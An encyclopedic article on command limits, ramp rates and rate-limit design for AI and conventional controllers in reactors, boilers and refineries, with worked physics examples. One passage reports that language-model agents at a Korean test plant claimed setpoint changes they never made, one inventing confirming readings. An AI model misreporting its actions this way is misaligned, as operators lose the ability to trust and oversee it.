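# Action envelopes and rate-of-change limits on AI controllers in power and process plants

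## What limits on a controller's commands do

An action envelope is the set of commands that an automatic controller may issue to a plant, usually a minimum and a maximum for each command. A rate-of-change limit is the largest change in a command allowed per second, minute or control step. When the limit applies to the plant's output, engineers call it a ramp rate. A power station with a ramp rate of 5 megawatts per minute needs at least twenty minutes to add 100 megawatts. Power stations, reactors and chemical plants had both kinds of limit long before they used artificial intelligence. The same limits now apply to learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation instead of from equations that an engineer wrote down.

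### The layers of plant control

The basic unit of plant control is the loop. The US standards institute NIST describes its parts in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property such as temperature or flow. A controller uses the measurement and a target value, called the setpoint, to calculate a command. An actuator, such as a valve, pump or motor, carries out the command on the process.

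Most basic controllers are proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, which compute their commands from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. They are cheap and robust, but they work less well in plants whose behaviour is strongly nonlinear or shifts over time.

Control loops are also layered. A supervisory controller reads data from many basic controllers and sends each its setpoint, and operators can change setpoints from their screens. According to NIST, cycle times across these layers range from milliseconds to minutes.

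The protection system sits beside this stack and shuts the plant down (trips it) when a measured value passes a fixed threshold. It typically has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and NIST notes that it is often independent of the basic control system, so that it keeps working if that system fails. Some newer designs let the two communicate. An action envelope instead acts on every command during normal operation, to keep the plant away from the point where the protection system has to trip it.

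*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways a learned controller can attach to this structure: it can tune an existing PID loop, replace the loop, work together with a controller that plans ahead on a model of the plant, or issue setpoints and schedules from above. The paper covers heating and cooling in buildings, but process plants use the same kind of loops. The four arrangements differ in authority, which is how far the controller can push the process with the actuators and range it has. A controller that replaces the loop moves the valve directly, while one that issues setpoints acts on the valve through a PID loop.

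AI in process plants usually works at the setpoint layer. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents built on large language models that recover from faults by adjusting a few supervisory setpoints while the PID loops below keep running. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, had a language model write new setpoints for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Official advice is more conservative. In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with seven partner agencies. It places language models mostly in the business network, well away from the equipment, and advises owners to limit active control by AI without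 a human in the loop.

The command that an envelope limits is often a setpoint, and its effect on the plant depends on the control loops and equipment below it. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) gives figures from a test plant in Korea that supplies very dry air to a chamber. Language-model agents could set the supply-air temperature anywhere between 15 °C and 21 °C. Each degree of setpoint change moved the chamber temperature by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C, over several hours. With this ratio, called the process gain, the full six-degree envelope let the agents change the chamber temperature by about one degree. With five times the gain, the same envelope would have allowed a change of about five degrees.

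### The clipping rule

The simplest way to apply both limits is to clip. Let p be the command that the AI proposes, u_prev the last command sent to the plant, R the rate limit and Δt the length of a control step. The rule first moves p to within RΔt of the last command, and then moves the result into the permitted range:

r = min(max(p, u_prev − RΔt), u_prev + RΔt)

u = min(max(r, u_min), u_max)

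For example, a valve might be 40% open, with a permitted range of 20% to 70%, a rate limit of 12 percentage points per minute and one control step per minute. The AI keeps proposing 90%.

| Minute | Proposed | After the rate limit | After the range (sent to the valve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 90% | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 90% | 76% | 70% |
| 4 | 90% | 82% | 70% |

The rate limit determines the valve's position for the first two minutes, until the valve reaches the upper limit of its allowed range and is held there. This gives an operator two minutes to notice an unwanted trend before the valve reaches that limit.

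The rate limit slows closing as well as opening, even when the command is correct. Suppose that in minute 5 the AI correctly proposes closing the valve to 20%. The valve moves to 58%, 46%, 34%, 22% and then 20%, in five one-minute steps. Whether five minutes is too long depends on the process safety time, which is the time from a failure to the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. Some plants therefore need different rates for opening and closing.

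The rate limit works only if u_prev is the command that the plant actually received. If the program stores the AI's own last proposal instead, the second request for 90% counts as no change and passes the rate limit. The order of the two clips can matter only when the last command lies outside the range. If an operator has opened the valve by hand to 85%, the rule as written sends it to 70%, a jump of 15 points that breaks the rate limit. With the clips in the opposite order, the valve moves to 73% and stays outside its range for another step, so an engineer has to choose which limit takes priority.

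Limiting each command separately can also upset the balance between commands. If a controller raises fuel and air in proportion and the air command reaches its limit first, the fuel keeps rising and the mixture becomes too rich, even though each command is within its own bounds. *FreeSpeed* (2026) reports the same effect on a simulated robot arm whose controller clips each component of a movement separately, which can change the movement's direction as well as its size. When the researchers doubled the step between commands, 59.7% of the commands exceeded the original bounds, so they widened the bounds. Widening bounds is an easier choice in a simulator than at a furnace. Scaling all the commands down by the same factor would also preserve the direction.

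Instead of clipping a bad command, the check that Joo and Kim built rejects it and keeps the old value. Besides checking range and step size, it caps the total change per hour and over the whole run, and it enforces a waiting time between changes. The cap on total change prevents a long series of small steps in one direction from carrying a command to the edge of its range, which limits on range and step size alone would allow.

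### A limit on commands is not a limit on the plant

A safe operating limit, such as a maximum reactor temperature, applies to the state of the plant, whereas an envelope restricts only the controller's commands. The plant's next state also depends on its present state and on disturbances, which an envelope does not restrict.

A controller can stay within its envelope while the process overheats. Suppose a reactor's cooling valve removes 10 kilowatts for each percent it is open, and the envelope restricts it to between 20% and 70%, so the controller can order at most 700 kilowatts of cooling. The reaction normally releases 500 kilowatts, but a change in the feed raises this to 800. The controller opens the valve to 70% and holds it there, while 100 kilowatts of heat accumulate in the vessel. If the contents take 2 megajoules to warm by one degree, the temperature rises 3 degrees a minute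 and uses up a 30-degree margin in ten minutes. Fully opening the valve would provide 1,000 kilowatts of cooling, enough to bring the temperature down, but the upper limit, which was set to prevent overcooling, keeps the controller from doing so.

In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) formulate limits on the command and limits on the state differently. The command must always lie in a permitted set, while the state must lie in its own set with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk the engineer accepts because no controller can rule out every disturbance. The standard framework for training a controller under constraints usually satisfies them only on average, which they consider insufficient for most engineering systems.

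Restricting commands to a range can guarantee safe states, given further assumptions about the plant. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) computes such a range and proves that any command within it respects the state limits. The proof assumes that a command in the middle of the range never drives a state variable beyond the values it reaches at the two ends. This is often reasonable for a cooling valve, but it can be false for a burner's air supply, because the flame is hottest at an intermediate mixture of air and fuel. The method therefore has to check the assumption one variable at a time.

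A hard limit on commands can also undermine a guarantee about the plant's state, because the guarantee may depend on commands that the limit rules out. Funnel control, for example, is a family of methods that keep a variable inside a band around its target. According to *Learning Input-Constrained Funnel Controllers from State Trajectory Data* (2026), existing versions that allow for limited actuators typically widen the band once the actuator reaches its limit, so they no longer guarantee the original band. Safety filters are programs that try to address this problem by checking whether each proposed command would lead to an unsafe state and changing it only if it would.

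### Where the limit sits

The same numbers give very different protection depending on where they are enforced.

| Place of the limit | The AI computes a wild command | The AI software crashes, or someone alters it | The plant's controller fails as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the AI software | Holds, if that part of the code works | Lost | Lost |
| In the plant's own controller | Holds | Holds for any command that arrives | Lost |
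| In the actuator hardware | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Inside the AI software, a limit can be as simple as a last line of code that clips the command. Some designs only smooth the commands. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) replaces each new action with a weighted average of recent ones to avoid abrupt changes. This makes control gentler but does not enforce a limit. Averaging three actions with equal weights would take the valve in the example from 40% to about 57% in the first minute, 73% in the second and 90% in the third, past both limits.

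A limit in the plant's own controller still works if the AI fails, provided that every command has to pass through it. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on experience with language-model agents at an X-ray source at Argonne National Laboratory, and advises developers not to rely on the agent to enforce physical boundaries. According to the paper, if firmware or the control library does not already enforce them, the agent's tools must contain the checks, along with limits on the rate of commands. An operator must also be able to override the agent at once.

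Clipping cannot help when no command arrives. If the AI freezes, the valve stays at its last position, which may be the wrong one an hour later. In *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore have the fixed logic around an AI component also specify when to accept the component's output, how long to wait for it, and what to do if it is invalid, late or missing. The guidance from CISA and its partners likewise calls for a fallback to conventional automation or manual control.

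Hardware limits still hold if all the software fails. A mechanical stop can keep a valve from opening past 70%, and a slow motor limits how fast it moves. But somebody has to go to the valve to change the limit, and until then it restricts the operators too, even in an emergency when they want the valve fully open. It would also restrict the protection system if that system used the same valve, which is one more reason to give the protection system its own actuators.

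### Why the limits suit learned controllers

Nobody can tell from a neural network's weights what it will do in a situation it has not encountered. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that language models and deep learning systems are often opaque, which makes their decisions hard to audit, and they leave open whether the tools for explaining such systems are good enough for plant control. An envelope avoids this problem because, for any number p, the clipping rule returns a command inside the range and within RΔt of the last one, provided the last one was also in range. An engineer can verify this from two lines of code and need not do so again when someone retrains the model. The guarantee requires p to be a number, and a corrupted value can pass through a careless comparison, so the code has to check for that first.

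In 14 live runs at the Korean plant, the agents sent 61 commands to the check, which refused 25. Fifteen of those named a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the cap on total change and one was too large a step. Joo and Kim had told the agents the goal but not the limits, so some refusals were bound to happen, and 14 runs on one plant are weak evidence of refusal rates elsewhere. The agents still brought the plant to its target in 12 runs. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes they had not made. In one of these, the agent issued no command for over three hours while reporting five changes and inventing readings to confirm four of them. Its account was useless as a safeguard in that run, but the check did not rely on it.

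A command can satisfy all these limits and still be a bad one, because a poor setpoint can be well within its allowed range. In Rosenthal's simulations, the language model brought the column to a new target with far less accumulated error than a well-tuned conventional controller, but it did badly at holding the column steady against disturbances.

The clipping rule also does not determine what the limits should be. The 20%, 70% and 12 points a minute in the example are invented, and the rule would enforce 0%, 100% and 50 points a minute in the same way. How far an envelope can be trusted at a real plant therefore depends on what damage its limits prevent, where their numbers come from, and what happens when the plant leaves the conditions they were chosen for.

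## Limits from reactor physics and thermal stress, 1950s to 1970s

Engineers calculated many of the early limits for reactors and steam plants from physics. The behaviour of the chain reaction determines how far and how fast a control rod may move. The stress in thick metal walls determines how fast a boiler, a turbine or a reactor vessel may warm up or cool down.

### Reactivity and the one-dollar threshold

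In a reactor, neutrons split uranium nuclei, which release heat and more neutrons. The multiplication factor k is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. At k = 1 the reactor is critical and its power is steady. Reactivity, written ρ, measures how far the chain reaction is from that state:

ρ = (k − 1) / k

Engineers often measure reactivity in pcm, or hundred-thousandths, so k = 1.001 corresponds to about 100 pcm. Control rods absorb neutrons, so withdrawing one raises the reactivity. A rod's worth is the total reactivity added by moving it from fully in to fully out.

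People and motors can control a reactor only because some of the neutrons arrive late. When uranium-235 splits, about 99.35% of the neutrons appear immediately, and the other 0.65% come from the decay of fission products, on average about 13 seconds later. When reactivity is below 650 pcm (0.65%), the prompt neutrons cannot sustain the chain reaction alone, and power grows only as fast as the delayed ones appear. At 100 pcm, power takes about a minute to grow by a factor of 2.7.

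Engineers call 650 pcm one dollar of reactivity. Above one dollar, prompt neutrons alone can sustain a growing chain reaction, and each prompt generation in a water-cooled reactor lasts a ten-thousandth of a second or less. If a generation lasts a twenty-thousandth of a second, a reactor at 750 pcm increases its power by a factor of 2.7 every twentieth of a second. That is about a thousand times as fast as power grows at 100 pcm.

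### The SL-1 accident

SL-1 was a small US Army reactor in Idaho, rated at 3 megawatts of heat. It was a prototype for plants that would heat and power remote radar stations. On 3 January 1961, during a maintenance shutdown, a crew of three was reconnecting the control rods to their drives. The job required lifting the central rod by hand about 10 centimetres. One of the men lifted it about 50 centimetres, and nobody has established why.

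Reactivity passed one dollar before the rod stopped moving. Within a few milliseconds, power reached about 20,000 megawatts, more than 6,000 times the rated output. The heat vaporised part of the fuel and drove the water above the core against the lid so hard that the whole vessel jumped nearly three metres, and all three men died.

With the drive disconnected, only the strength of the man lifting the central rod limited its speed. Withdrawing that rod could also add enough reactivity to take the reactor past one dollar, even with all the other rods in. Only the design of the core could have limited that amount. After the accident, it became a standard requirement that a reactor stay shut down even with its most powerful rod fully withdrawn.

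### General Design Criterion 28

The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, published draft design rules in 1967 and the final version in February 1971. Its *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants. Criterion 28, which covers the kind of event that destroyed SL-1, requires "appropriate limits on the potential amount and rate of reactivity increase". The limits are appropriate if an accident would cause no more than slight local yielding in the vessel and pipes that hold the coolant, and would not disturb the core enough to make cooling it significantly harder.

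The criterion gives no figure for either limit. It lists the accidents a designer has to consider: a rod that coolant pressure ejects from the core, a rod that drops out, a broken steam line, changes in coolant temperature and pressure, and a rush of cold water. The designer then works back from the permitted damage to the reactivity each accident may add, so the limits can differ between reactors.

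Criterion 25 sets a stricter standard for milder faults. The protection system must keep the fuel within its design limits after any single malfunction of the reactivity controls, such as an accidental rod withdrawal or an unplanned dilution of the neutron absorber dissolved in the coolant. Criterion 11 requires that the core's immediate natural response at power tend to counteract a rapid rise in reactivity. The Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in 1986, lacked that property at low power.

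The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over these rules in 1975. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a broad revision of reactor licensing, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (NRC, 2026), that would change Criterion 28. The proposed rule would keep the wording on amount and rate and both tests of damage, but remove rod ejection and rod dropout from the list of accidents. Designers would instead consider the largest and fastest reactivity increase that a failure or malfunction of the reactivity control systems could cause.

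An applicant could then propose and justify an accident that suits its design. The NRC expects this to remove unnecessary conservatism from safety analyses. The effect depends on which failures the agency accepts as credible. Ejection is usually the fastest way to add reactivity, so a designer who no longer has to assume it could justify rods of greater worth. The existing text already has an exception for designs that positively prevent ejection, but none for dropout.

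Elsewhere, the proposed rule would require applicants who want alternative acceptance criteria to supply risk insights, show adequate safety margins and run a programme to monitor whether the criteria remain valid. The change to Criterion 28 would let them choose a different reactivity accident without supplying that information. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reported that the comment period would end on 31 August and that the final rule was expected in December 2026. Until a final rule takes effect, the existing list of accidents applies.

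### Showing that the trip comes in time

A safety analysis has to apply these general criteria to a particular rod drive. The standard case is an uncontrolled rod withdrawal, in which a fault in the drive system keeps pulling out a rod or a group of rods, called a bank. The NRC's *Design-Specific Review Standard for mPower iPWR Design*, an interim 2013 document for a small pressurised-water reactor, describes how reviewers check the calculation for this case.

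The analyst starts with the rod arrangement that adds reactivity fastest, with the greatest worth per step and the highest speed the drive can reach. The analyst sets initial power to the lowest level this arrangement allows, and coolant flow, pressure and temperature to the extremes that leave the least margin before a layer of steam insulates the fuel.

Hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons, which slows the rise, but the analyst has to use a cautious value for this effect. If warmer coolant would also reduce reactivity, the analyst may set that benefit to zero. The NRC calls for conservative trip delays and for a check on how the changing pattern of neutrons in the core affects the detectors. The analysis also assumes that the plant loses its outside power supply and suffers the worst single equipment failure at the same time. The reactor passes if the fuel still keeps its margin against steam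 blanketing and its centre stays below the melting point.

The drive speed limits how fast a bank can add reactivity. In a simplified example, each step of the bank adds 10 pcm and the drive makes at most 72 steps a minute. At full speed, reactivity rises by 720 pcm a minute, or 12 pcm per second, and a reactor that starts exactly critical reaches one dollar of reactivity in 54 seconds if nothing counteracts the rise.

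Power climbs long before that. If all the delayed neutrons are treated as one group, the fractional growth of power per second is approximately

(dρ/dt + λρ) / (β − ρ)

where β is one dollar, or 650 pcm, and λ is the decay rate of the delayed-neutron sources, about 0.08 per second. The denominator shrinks as the reactivity approaches one dollar, so the growth accelerates.

| Time after the start | Reactivity | Power, as a multiple of the starting power |
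|---|---|---|
| 27 seconds | 325 pcm | about 5 |
| 43 seconds | 520 pcm | about 170 |
| 49 seconds | 585 pcm | about 4,400 |
| 54 seconds | 650 pcm | the formula no longer applies |

Suppose the protection system trips the reactor at 25% of full power and the rods begin to fall half a second later. If the withdrawal starts at 1% of full power, the power reaches the trip level after about 37 seconds. The reactivity is then about 450 pcm, and the power rises only to about 28% before the rods fall. If the withdrawal starts at a millionth of full power, the power reaches the trip level after about 52 seconds, with the reactivity at about 620 pcm. The power is then doubling roughly every third of a second, and it passes 70% during the half-second delay. The lower start is worse because the drive has longer to add reactivity before the reactor trips, which is why the reviewers insisted on the lowest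 possible starting power.

If the drive ran at five times the speed, reactivity in the second case would pass one dollar while power was still well below the trip level. The trip would come too late to prevent a power surge, and only the heating of the fuel could limit it. An engineer who raises either the drive speed or the trip delay therefore has to check the other.

The analysis applies whether the rods move because of a broken relay, a mistaken operator or a learned controller that orders full withdrawal, provided that the command passes through the same drive at the same maximum speed. It has a gap, because Criterion 25 concerns single malfunctions. A controller with authority over both the rods and the dissolved absorber could withdraw the rods while diluting the absorber. An analysis that treats these as two separate faults would miss the combination, so the analyst would have to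 treat a malfunction of the controller itself as the single fault.

### Rod speed, sequence and worth

The simplest limit on control rods is their speed, because the motor or latch mechanism in the drive imposes it. This limit applies only to ordinary movement. In a trip, the rods of most pressurised-water reactors fall under gravity and are fully inserted in a few seconds, so the slow drive does not delay a shutdown. Speed also has a lower bound, because Criterion 26 requires reactivity controls that can keep up with planned power changes, including xenon burn-off. Xenon is a fission product that absorbs neutrons and disappears faster when power rises.

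A rod withdrawn at a fixed speed adds reactivity at a varying rate, because its worth per step is small near the top and bottom of the core and largest in between, where there are more neutrons for it to absorb. Operators therefore withdraw the banks in a set sequence, and in many reactors one bank starts to move before the previous one has finished, which evens out the rate. Some boiling-water reactors have a rod worth minimiser, which blocks operators from withdrawing a rod out of sequence at low power, when a single rod can have an unusually high worth.

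The limit on rod worth matters most when the drive no longer holds the rod. If the housing of a rod drive breaks in a pressurised-water reactor, the coolant can push the rod out in about a tenth of a second. A rod with 400 pcm of worth still inserted would then add reactivity at about 4,000 pcm per second, over 300 times the rate in the example above. A limit on motor speed would not help. But 400 pcm is less than one dollar, so a reactor that was just critical would not become prompt critical. Insertion limits restrict how deep the rods may sit at each power level, which limits the reactivity that an ejected rod could add. They also keep enough rod worth outside the core to shut the reactor down when the rods drop.

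The permitted control rod positions change over the life of the fuel. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2007), the manual for its licence reviewers, lists the withdrawal order and insertion limits as functions of power and core life. Reviewers also look at allowances for stuck or misaligned rods, and at uncertainties from manufacturing tolerances, calculation errors, worn absorber material and departures from planned operation.

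The NRC accepts that operators may keep the core's power distribution within its limits by procedure, without an automatic trip, if the instruments and alarms give them enough information. Such a limit binds only those who follow the procedure, so anyone who puts an automatic controller in charge of the control rods has to turn the procedure into code first. Otherwise, the controller's envelope will be wider than the one the operators observed.

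### A ramp rate from thermal stress

Thermal stress in thick steel walls also limits how fast a plant may change, even when no chain reaction is involved. When hot steam touches one side of a wall, that side warms first. The cooler metal behind it restricts its expansion, which puts the heated surface into compression. When the plant cools, the surface shrinks against the warmer metal and goes into tension.

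To find the stress, take a flat wall of thickness L with insulation on its outer face, and let the temperature of its inner face rise at a steady rate R. After a while every point in the wall warms at the same rate. The heat equation then reduces to

R = κ d²T/dx²

where x is the distance from the insulated face and κ is the thermal diffusivity, a measure of how quickly heat spreads through the material. No heat crosses the insulated face, so the solution is

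T(x) = T(0) + Rx² / (2κ)

The heated surface is hotter than the insulated face by RL²/(2κ). Averaging across the wall shows that the mean is hotter than the insulated face by RL²/(6κ). The surface therefore differs from the mean by

ΔT = RL² / (3κ)

If the wall cannot bend, the stress at the surface is

σ = EαΔT / (1 − ν)

Here E is the stiffness of the steel, about 200 gigapascals, and α is its expansion per degree, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Poisson's ratio ν, about 0.3, appears because the surrounding metal restrains the surface in two directions at once. Each degree of difference produces about 3.4 megapascals (MPa) of stress. With κ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s, a wall 10 centimetres thick that warms by 2 °C per minute develops a difference of about 9 °C and a stress of about 32 MPa.

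| Wall thickness | Surface minus mean at 2 °C per minute | Stress at 2 °C per minute | Ramp rate that produces 100 MPa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 2.3 °C | 8 MPa | 25 °C per minute |
| 10 cm | 9.3 °C | 32 MPa | 6.3 °C per minute |
| 20 cm | 37 °C | 127 MPa | 1.6 °C per minute |

Doubling the thickness quadruples the stress, so the thickest part usually limits how fast the whole plant can ramp. An engineer who knows the permitted stress can read the rate limit from the last column. Choosing that stress is partly an economic decision. A single start at high stress seldom breaks anything, but repeated cycles start cracks, so a plant that has to start every day for thirty years needs a slower ramp than one that starts twice a year.

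The formula assumes a long, steady ramp. In the 10-centimetre wall, the full temperature difference takes more than ten minutes to develop, so a short ramp causes less stress than the values in the table. A sudden 50 °C rise in surface temperature causes more, about 170 MPa, because the mean wall temperature has no time to change. A limit on the hourly average would permit that jump if the temperature then stayed level for the rest of the hour. The limit therefore has to apply over an interval that is short compared with the wall's response time.

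### Boiler drums, turbine rotors and reactor vessels

A boiler drum is a thick steel cylinder in which steam separates from boiling water. The water temperature follows the pressure, so operators have to control the pressure to limit how fast the water heats. The boiling point rises by about 21 °C between 1 and 2 bar, but by only about 0.7 °C between 100 and 101 bar. With a limit of 2 °C per minute, the first of these increases takes about ten minutes and the second about twenty seconds. A constant pressure ramp would therefore either overstress the cold drum or be far slower than necessary at high pressure.

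Drums also have holes where pipes enter, and the stress at the edges of these holes is two or three times that in plain wall. Internal pressure puts the metal there in tension. During heating, the thermal stress at the inner surface is compressive and partly cancels this tension. During cooling, the thermal stress is tensile and adds to the tension, so a drum at high pressure can need a lower limit on its cooling rate than on its heating rate.

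A turbine rotor is a solid steel forging that steam heats from the outside. For a cylinder of radius a, the same derivation gives

ΔT = Ra² / (8κ)

When a rotor 60 centimetres across warms at 2 °C per minute, its surface is about 31 °C hotter than its average temperature, and the surface stress is about 107 MPa. Because the rotor spins at thousands of revolutions a minute, engineers have usually estimated its internal temperature from measurements on the stationary casing and a calculation of how heat flows inward. Turbine makers supplied operators with starting charts that gave slower ramps for a cold rotor than for one still warm from the previous day. Operators also match the first steam to the metal's temperature, since a mismatch acts like the sudden jump described above.

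Reactor vessels can have walls 20 centimetres thick or more. A common American limit for heating and cooling them is 100 °F, or about 55 °C, per hour. At that rate, the formula gives a temperature difference of about 17 °C and a stress of about 59 MPa in a 20-centimetre wall. Vessel steel yields at roughly 350 MPa, so this stress would be harmless in sound new metal. The limit allows for a possible crack in steel that has aged.

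### Ramp limits for fuel

The fuel in a water-cooled reactor can require slower power changes than any of the steel around it. The fuel consists of ceramic uranium dioxide pellets stacked in thin zirconium alloy tubes, called cladding. Fresh pellets have a small gap around them, but over months of operation the pellets swell, coolant pressure squeezes the cladding inward, and the gap closes.

When power then rises, the pellets heat and expand while the cladding stays close to the temperature of the water outside it. If the average temperature of a pellet 8 mm across rises by 300 °C, its diameter grows by about 24 micrometres, or 0.3%. Stretching cladding with a stiffness of 80 GPa by the same fraction would produce a stress of about 240 MPa. Cracks in the pellets concentrate the strain at a few points, where iodine from fission attacks the stretched metal. The cladding can split and leak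 radioactive material into the coolant.

Cladding failures of this kind after power increases led manufacturers to issue ramp limits in the 1970s. General Electric advised operators of its boiling-water reactors to limit power increases above a threshold to a few tenths of a kilowatt per metre of fuel rod per hour. The slow rise gives the cladding time to relax by creep, a gradual permanent stretching under load. After a period at the higher power, operators could change power more quickly up to that level, because the cladding had adapted to the larger pellets.

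The permitted rate therefore depends on the history of each part of the core. Two reactors at 70% power may need different ramps if one ran at full power yesterday and the other has run at 70% for two months, because fuel pellets shrink at lower power and the cladding slowly closes in around them. A clipping rule that stores only the last command cannot distinguish the two reactors. Moving a control rod also raises the power of the fuel beside it much more than the average, so a modest ramp in total output can exceed the limit locally. These limits, along with economics and a US rule on who may change a reactor's power to follow demand, helped keep American reactors at steady output.

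Later fuel designs reduced the problem, for instance with a soft inner lining that spreads the strain, but did not eliminate it. The NRC still lists this mechanism, called pellet-cladding interaction, among the causes of fuel failure that reviewers consider.

### Vessel limits that move with age

Vessel steel changes from tough to brittle as it cools through a range of temperatures. Fast neutrons from the core displace atoms in the steel, which gradually raises that range. A vessel that was tough at 50 °C when new may be brittle at that temperature decades later. Criterion 31 requires designers to account for irradiation, stresses during temperature changes and the size of flaws, so that the steel does not behave in a brittle manner. Criterion 32 requires a programme to monitor the vessel material over time.

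In the early 1970s the American Society of Mechanical Engineers added a method to its code that converts this requirement into an action envelope for pressure and temperature. Engineers assume a crack a quarter of the way through the wall, far deeper than any that inspectors would be expected to miss. They then require

2K_p + K_t ≤ K_c

K_p is the load that internal pressure puts on the tip of the crack, and the factor of two is a safety margin. K_t is the load from uneven temperature, which grows with the cooling rate. K_c is the toughness of the steel, the load at which the crack would start to run. The present code takes it from the lower edge of test data, in units of MPa√m:

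K_c = 36.5 + 22.8 exp[0.036 (T − T_ref)]

T is the temperature of the metal at the crack tip in degrees Celsius, and T_ref is a reference temperature that marks the change from brittle to tough. The original method used a lower and therefore more cautious curve.

For a vessel with an inner radius of 2.2 metres and a 20-centimetre wall that cools at 55 °C per hour, K_t is about 18, and each megapascal of pressure adds about 9.1 to the doubled pressure term. The highest permitted pressure, in megapascals, is therefore about (K_c − 18) / 9.1. The table compares a new vessel, with a reference temperature of 0 °C, with the same vessel after neutrons have raised its reference temperature to 60 °C. Full operating pressure is 15.5 MPa.

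| Metal temperature | Permitted pressure, new vessel | Permitted pressure, aged vessel |
|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 13 MPa | 3 MPa |
| 60 °C | full | 4.5 MPa |
| 80 °C | full | 7 MPa |
| 100 °C | full | 13 MPa |
| 120 °C | full | full |

Ageing moves the whole curve 60 °C to the right. If the operators kept using the original curve, they could apply 13 MPa at 40 °C, about four times the pressure the steel now allows. Every reading would be within the written limit, and no instrument on the vessel would show that the limit was now wrong.

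Engineers keep the curve current by testing samples of the vessel's steel, which they place inside the vessel between the core and the wall. The samples are closer to the core than the wall is and receive neutrons faster, so they show in advance how the wall will behave. The plant removes some of them at intervals, and a laboratory breaks them at a series of temperatures to find the new reference temperature. Engineers then estimate the neutron dose that the wall will have received by some future date and draw a curve that is valid up to that dose. They replace the curve when the wall reaches it.

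The estimate rests on assumptions about the power level, the fraction of time the plant runs, the type of fuel cycle and the vessel's design life. According to the NRC, reviewers look at these along with the calculation's uncertainties. A different arrangement of fuel can send more or fewer neutrons to the wall and so bring the expiry date forward or push it back. Even when the estimate is right, ageing narrows the range of pressures available during start-up and shutdown, because the upper limit falls while the minimum pressure the coolant pumps need to run without damage stays the same.

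These methods suit embrittlement because it is slow, nearly always goes in one direction, and can be measured on samples that age ahead of the vessel. Few other kinds of drift have all three properties.

Recalculating the curve also does not stop the plant from cooling faster than the curve permits. In March 1978 someone at the Rancho Seco reactor in California dropped a light bulb into a control panel and short-circuited the power supply to many instruments. The plant's automatic control system acted on false readings and disrupted the flow of water to the steam generators. After the reactor tripped, too much cold water entered the generators. The coolant temperature fell by about 165 °C in little more than an hour, well over twice the usual limit, while the pressure stayed high. The vessel, which had been in commercial service for only about three years, survived. In 1985 the NRC added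 a rule that requires a plant to show that its vessel could withstand such an event if the vessel's reference temperature exceeds a set threshold.

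## Limits inside predictive controllers and the instability rate limits can cause, 1979 to 2003

The clipping rule applies a limit after the controller finishes its calculation, so the calculation may rely on moves the plant never receives. During the 1970s, engineers in oil refining began to include the limits in the calculation. Their method, model predictive control (MPC), uses a model of the process to choose commands that stay within the limits for many steps ahead.

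### Dynamic Matrix Control

Engineers at Shell Oil first applied their version in 1973, and two of them, Cutler and Ramaker, presented it in 1979 as Dynamic Matrix Control (DMC). Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, describe how it worked. The model came from tests on the plant, in which engineers changed one command by a step and recorded how each output responded over time. Because the model was linear, the program could predict the future by adding up the responses to past and planned moves. At each control step, a controller of this kind does the following:

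1. It predicts the outputs over a fixed period ahead.
2. It calculates the series of moves that minimises a cost, mainly the squared distance between the outputs and their targets.
3. It sends only the first move to the plant.
4. At the next step it measures the outputs again and repeats the whole calculation.

The repetition lets the controller correct for disturbances and errors in the model. Most later products added the gap between the latest measurement and its predicted value to all further predictions, which assumes that whatever caused the gap will stay constant.

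The 1979 algorithm had no limits on its commands. In 1980 Prett and Gillette described a modified version for a catalytic cracker, the refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. When a predicted command came close to its limit, their program added an equation that moved the command away from the limit. In 1983 Shell's engineers replaced this method with a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation that minimises a squared cost within linear limits. Ordinary software can reliably find the single lowest point of that cost.

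For one command u and one output y, the calculation in later products looked roughly like this:

minimise Σ [q(y_j − y_target)² + w s_j²] + Σ λ(Δu_j)²

subject to

u_min ≤ u_j ≤ u_max

−RΔt ≤ Δu_j ≤ RΔt

y_min − s_j ≤ y_j ≤ y_max + s_j, with s_j ≥ 0

The first sum covers every predicted step and the second covers every planned move. Δu_j is the change in the command at step j, and the model links the moves to the predicted outputs y_j. The weights q, w and λ determine how much each term matters, and s_j is how far the output exceeds its limit.

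Including the limits in the calculation helps most when a controller sends several commands. Suppose two burners heat the same stream, which needs 100 units of heat, and each percent of valve opening supplies one unit. Without limits, the cheapest split is 80% on the first burner and 20% on the second. If the first burner may not exceed 70%, clipping the finished answer gives 70% and 20%, leaving the stream ten units short of heat until feedback corrects the error. A controller that includes the limit in its calculation chooses 70% and 30% immediately.

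A predictive controller can also allow for a slow actuator. If a colder feed will reach a furnace in six minutes and the fuel valve will need to be 30 points further open by then, a valve limited to 5 points per minute has to start moving now. The optimiser balances the slight overheating from an early start against the underheating from a late one.

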